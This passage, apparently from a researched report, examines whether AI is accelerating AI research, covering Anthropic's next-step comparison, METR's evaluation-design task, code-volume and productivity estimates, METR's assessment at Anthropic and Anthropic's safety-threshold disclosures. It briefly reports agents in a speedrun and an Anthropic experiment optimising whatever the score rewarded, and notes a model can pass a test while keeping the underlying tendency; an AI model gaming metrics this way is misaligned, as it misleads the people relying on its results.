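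Other possible explanations are that authors are unusually strict about work on their own question or prefer their own approach. Two papers are also too few to establish a failure rate. A fairer comparison would have reviewers judge studies by agents and people on the same questions without knowing which was which, as METR did when it showed maintainers unlabelled code.

Success against ten chosen failures would not show that the same methods prevent failures nobody has listed. A model can also stop failing a test and still have the tendency that caused it to fail.

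### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure one small part of research judgment, the choice of what to do next. It went through its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

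Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Neither figure shows that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic says the comparison is not like for like. It picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Claude could make better suggestions at those moments and still have worse judgment overall. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well. The judge was also a Claude model, and may have favoured suggestions like its own.

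The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, since they all faced the same moments. It also covers only decisions within investigations that researchers had already begun.

### Deciding what is worth measuring

METR's November report measured longer time horizons and also included more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and its researchers scored the designs. This tests judgment well because no program can check whether an evaluation is worth having. A designer has to think of an ability that matters, find tasks that reveal it, and anticipate how a model might pass without having it.

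Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers also have to tell strong arguments from weak ones when no experiment can decide between them, although philosophical arguments have little to do with training a model.

In the title of METR's report, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "improving rapidly" and becoming harder to measure. That is compatible with "Not one was useful", even though the quote sounds as if models can't do this work at all and aren't getting better at it. The title covers a range of abilities, many of them in software, while the press accounts single out one of the weakest results. The count of useful designs also stays at zero until one is good enough, however much the designs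 improve before then.

A count of approved proposals can also hide near misses. In August 2025, METR's staff judged none of an agent's code ready to use, but some of it needed only a short repair. A rejected evaluation design might also need only a small correction, or its central idea might be worthless. A count of zero is stronger evidence against the agent if the same reviewers would have approved most human proposals.

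Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that agents will soon be able to direct research because they are good at carrying it out. Agents might be worse at directing it, according to Newsroom America, because companies can't easily reward models in training for choosing a good research direction. Companies can reward code that passes a program's checks, but the success of a research direction is hard to define and may take a long time to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing models on them.

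Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The results on choosing a next step are a small piece of evidence for this. But people can judge an explanation of a joke almost at once. They may need months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so companies will have fewer examples to train on.

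An agent that can only improve a given measure also needs people to notice when the measure has stopped being useful. In both the speedrun and Anthropic's experiment, the agents did what the score rewarded. But the speedrun's maintainer could see that stopping at the exact finish line would not help anyone else, and Anthropic found that a method with a nearly perfect score did not transfer cleanly to its larger models.

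A company could test this ability by giving agents a budget and a broad aim, such as making the next model more reliable, and letting them choose the projects. Experienced researchers would get the same budget and aim, and the company would compare how much each group improved the finished model. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and it would need many projects on each side because luck would affect any single one. It would also measure the judgment that people still supply when they set the goal and decide how to score the results.

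## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI development

Tests like the speedrun measure what an agent can add to one piece of research. Finding out whether AI helps a company develop its models faster requires looking at the whole company, and the figures companies publish measure quite different things.

| | What it counts | Example from 2026 | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What a company puts into research, such as spending on agents or lines of code | The share of OpenAI's research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months | Cheaper agents, longer code |
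| Process | How people and agents do the research, such as experiments run or work that AI leads | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August | Delegating easier or less useful work |
| Outputs | How fast new models improve | Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | More chips, more staff, catching up with rivals |

Only outputs bear directly on self-improvement. A company could run 100 times as many agents and get little from them except code that can't run until a chip is free. It could also run more experiments without making more progress, if each one is smaller or tests an idea that once seemed not worth testing. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in agents' share of compute started from a low base. A share can't exceed 100%, so agents must have been using at most 1% of that compute six months earlier. The rise mostly reflects researchers starting to use agents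 heavily.

Outputs have drawbacks too. Nobody can test a model until months after researchers do the work behind it, and its improvement can have many causes. Once a company's models are known to be improving faster, inputs and process measures can help identify the cause.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

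Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time horizon study, calculated what the eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps them with nothing else. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives:

U = M^β

Here M is the growth in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in their total output. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

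The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. If it couldn't, each hour of thinking would require a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the hours they spend thinking, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, and Kwa infers that they had a use for at least some of the extra code. His estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a plausible range of assumptions about how easily code replaces other work. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, and he settled on about 2.5.

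The result depends on a new line of code being worth about as much as an old one. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If padding makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long, Kwa's estimate drops to around 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

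Kwa argues that padding explains little of the recent growth, because agents already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters, output rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't cover unnecessary code, which people probably write more of as code becomes easier to produce. Kwa also warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

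### The share of research that Claude leads

Claude led 26% of AI R&D in August, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a process measure that weights tasks by human time. If those tasks now took people no time, and people would otherwise have done all of them, the bottleneck formula implies that the work would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true gain from these tasks is probably smaller, because people still supervise them and some would not have been done without Claude. But the index leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%. If Claude halved the time people needed for every task without leading any, research would go twice as fast, but the index would be zero.

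That omission matters at Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The trend could easily slow before then if people gave Claude the easiest work first.

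### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Companies also ask their staff how much more they get done with AI. METR's trial in early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust the answers. METR decided at random whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still relevant because the developers were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

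METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who applied. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

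Without a usable trial, researchers rely on surveys. METR (2026) reported in May that engineers and researchers estimated AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR expects answers about speed to exceed answers about value. For example, if AI helps someone build a project diagram 20 times as fast, but they could easily have done without the diagram, the value of their work barely changes.

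Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison gives no reason to think that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them.

METR reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but for other reasons, including METR's own tests of the model.

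### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. It could mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI was as useful as making the company four times as large, or that it was as useful as having everyone think, talk, read and write four times as fast.

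Making everyone four times faster would help far more than hiring four times as many people, because a large team has to divide and coordinate its work. If people choose tasks because AI is good at them, a fourfold gain on those tasks may be worth little. Greenblatt doubted that AI was helping Anthropic as much as making everyone there four times faster would. His best guess was a speed-up of about 1.55 times.

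He also estimated how much faster models would improve with such a gain. Research needs experiments as well as labour, so he assumed that progress in algorithms grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45. Quadrupling labour without adding computing power would then make algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He credited algorithms with two thirds of the progress in models and larger training runs with the other third, and assumed that AI speeds up only the algorithms' share. Models would therefore improve 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

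Applying the same steps to other estimates gives this table.

| Estimate of how much AI multiplies labour | Uplift | Implied pace of model progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.2 times |
| Kwa's calculation from code volume | 2.5 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.75 times |
| Needed to double the pace | 5.3 | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff in October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 times |

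The right-hand column is very uncertain. Greenblatt also considers powers of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold uplift would make models improve 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic was much more cautious, estimating that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or around fortyfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that estimate and asked the company to publish the model behind it or let outsiders review it in private.

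The twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. It is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The polls may still show that staff find each new model more helpful than the last, but not by how much.

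### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its November assessment, METR had much better evidence than polls. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of the company's spending on running agents, and its forecasts for future models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

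METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team disagreed with one another. According to thezvi, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

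The main published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

### How solid is the 1.9?

The confidence interval covers chance variation in the scores, but not the large effect of choosing which models to include and how to draw the trend.

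| Method | Pace after the change, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| A single jump at the first Mythos model, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Lowest and highest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 times |

The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They make a modest acceleration seem quite possible and don't rule out one larger than METR's estimate.

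METR's report includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which fill in the most recent months. Without them, thezvi concedes, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and then rose at the old pace. Moving to a larger kind of model would produce that pattern even if the company's research had not sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and judged that the unreleased models rule out a jump alone. But a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matched the points well. If that is right, Anthropic's current pace is 1.6 times the old one, and part of the 1.9 figure reflects a gain that the company can't expect to repeat every year.

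Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with rivals, which Naam argues accounts for much of the company's acceleration in the public record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models gain 15 points a year, and that Anthropic's models had improved at the same rate but were 8 points behind. If Anthropic caught up in one year by adopting methods its rivals already used, its models would gain 23 points that year, about 1.5 times their old pace, without any help from AI. After that, they would go back to gaining 15 points a year.

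The lower figure for all developers fits that explanation, but METR offers two others. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Possibly, Anthropic also uses AI better than its rivals, in which case including those rivals would hide a real change.

Time horizons provide a rough check. On dprkay's reading, the newer trend in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so the older one, at half that rate, rose by about 15. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they do on Epoch AI's index, horizons should now be doubling about every two months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 17 points a year. The comparison is loose because METR's figure also covers other companies' models and may include months before the acceleration. Still, someone looking only at public time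 horizons would not have noticed that progress had doubled.

According to Infobae, METR itself gives reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, as AI takes over more research tasks, progress may be speeding up more than an average over the past year would show.

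### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the faster progress by increasing its training compute faster than before. Compute may well have kept growing, but the trend from before October 2025 already includes the effect of growing compute. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this number substantially uncertain.

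The percentage applies only to the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1, a pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The table shows how this result changes with other assumptions.

| Overall pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
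| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 times | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

AI's average contribution over the whole year was probably below 1.7, because METR's 80% figure is for October 2026 and METR believes other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR has not published most of its reasons for crediting AI. Its public reasons are that training compute did not cause the change and that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. For the reasons given above, the interviews and surveys are weak evidence. Ruling out training compute still leaves other explanations, such as more staff, more computing power for experiments, or more money for training data. METR had information about some of these, and readers have to trust that it took them into account.

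According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they left open how much came from AI. Their finding may conflict with METR's less than it appears to, because both can include the same spending. If Anthropic spends a million dollars running Claude agents that do research, an economist counts the money as increased spending, while METR counts the work as research done by AI. Separating the two would require estimating what Anthropic would have achieved by spending the same million on people, or on experiments that people designed.

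*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour must have grown if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Because better algorithms are only one source of progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

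The agreement does little to confirm the poll answer of 12, because slightly different assumptions could as easily have made the calculation produce 4 or 15. With Greenblatt's division of progress between algorithms and training runs, and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a pace of 2 requires about 6 times the labour, but a pace of 1.7 requires only about 4 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain.

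According to an account published by KSL, METR believes AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which METR takes to mean that AI could soon do so. If METR is right about the pace of progress, people using AI as an assistant have been enough to speed it up considerably.

### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

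Anthropic's own estimates of the speedup from AI rose during 2026. In April it said the speedup was well short of a doubling. In its public risk report for August, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less sure of this, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements.

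METR read both the public report and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

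The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would be more informative than "less than 2", which a reader might have taken to mean 1.2 or 1.5. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not reached its threshold by 15 July.

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at two years of progress in one year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions for meeting it. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it ever sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. A doubling that Anthropic has observed or expects can meet the threshold.

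On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers the pace of the company's research as well as the abilities of any one model.

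It makes sense to base a safety rule on a forecast, because a company that waits for benchmark scores will learn of an acceleration only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that this had already happened to it. The filing doesn't give the expected size or timing of the acceleration, and Anthropic had METR remove its forecasts for future models from the public assessment. The announcement is therefore a reason for Anthropic to tighten its security, but because it is based on a forecast rather than a measurement, it gives outsiders only weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

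Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's assessment in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

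Naam calls it irresponsible to withhold the best evidence while announcing that the pace of progress is about to double, and points out that OpenAI has published far more about how its agents perform. McCandlish's reason is a fair one for hiding particular methods, but it is less convincing for figures such as growth in headcount or in compute for experiments, which would help outsiders judge the cause without revealing how to train a model. METR's published summary doesn't make clear how much of the redacted material consisted of such figures.

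### Evidence for acceleration, for its cause and for compounding

Acceleration is the easiest to establish. Anthropic, or an evaluator with access, would run old and new models on tests chosen in advance, including some loosely defined tasks that people have to judge, and would publish every score. The testing would need to last more than a few months. In one quarter, a company gains about 7 points at the new pace and 4 at the old one. That 3-point difference could easily mislead, because dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between unreleased and public models that seem to be versions of the same model. Another full-year gain of 29 points would be hard to explain as a single jump or as catching up.

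Showing that AI caused faster progress requires a comparison with research that had less help from AI. Few researchers would now agree to work without it, but a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and compare what the two groups contribute to the next training run. METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 used this method on a single task. OpenAI could make a similar comparison using its August decision to limit Astra to more secure environments. Some teams presumably lost more help than others, and the company could check whether those teams' research slowed down more. A company could also list the improvements that made its latest model better than the previous one and trace how people and agents found each of them.

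Evidence of compounding would have to show that the pace keeps rising while the numbers of people and chips grow no faster than before. A single change from 15 points a year to 29 could be a lasting one-time increase or the start of continued acceleration. Cotra's reasoning offers some support for acceleration, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more each year just to maintain the new pace. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

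The next year should show fairly clearly whether the pace of improvement is steady or rising again. A steady pace would add about 29 points to Anthropic's best score by October 2027, while a pace 1.9 times faster would add about 55. The result will be harder to interpret if the company spends the proceeds of its share sale on many more researchers and chips, since either could raise the score without any help from Claude.
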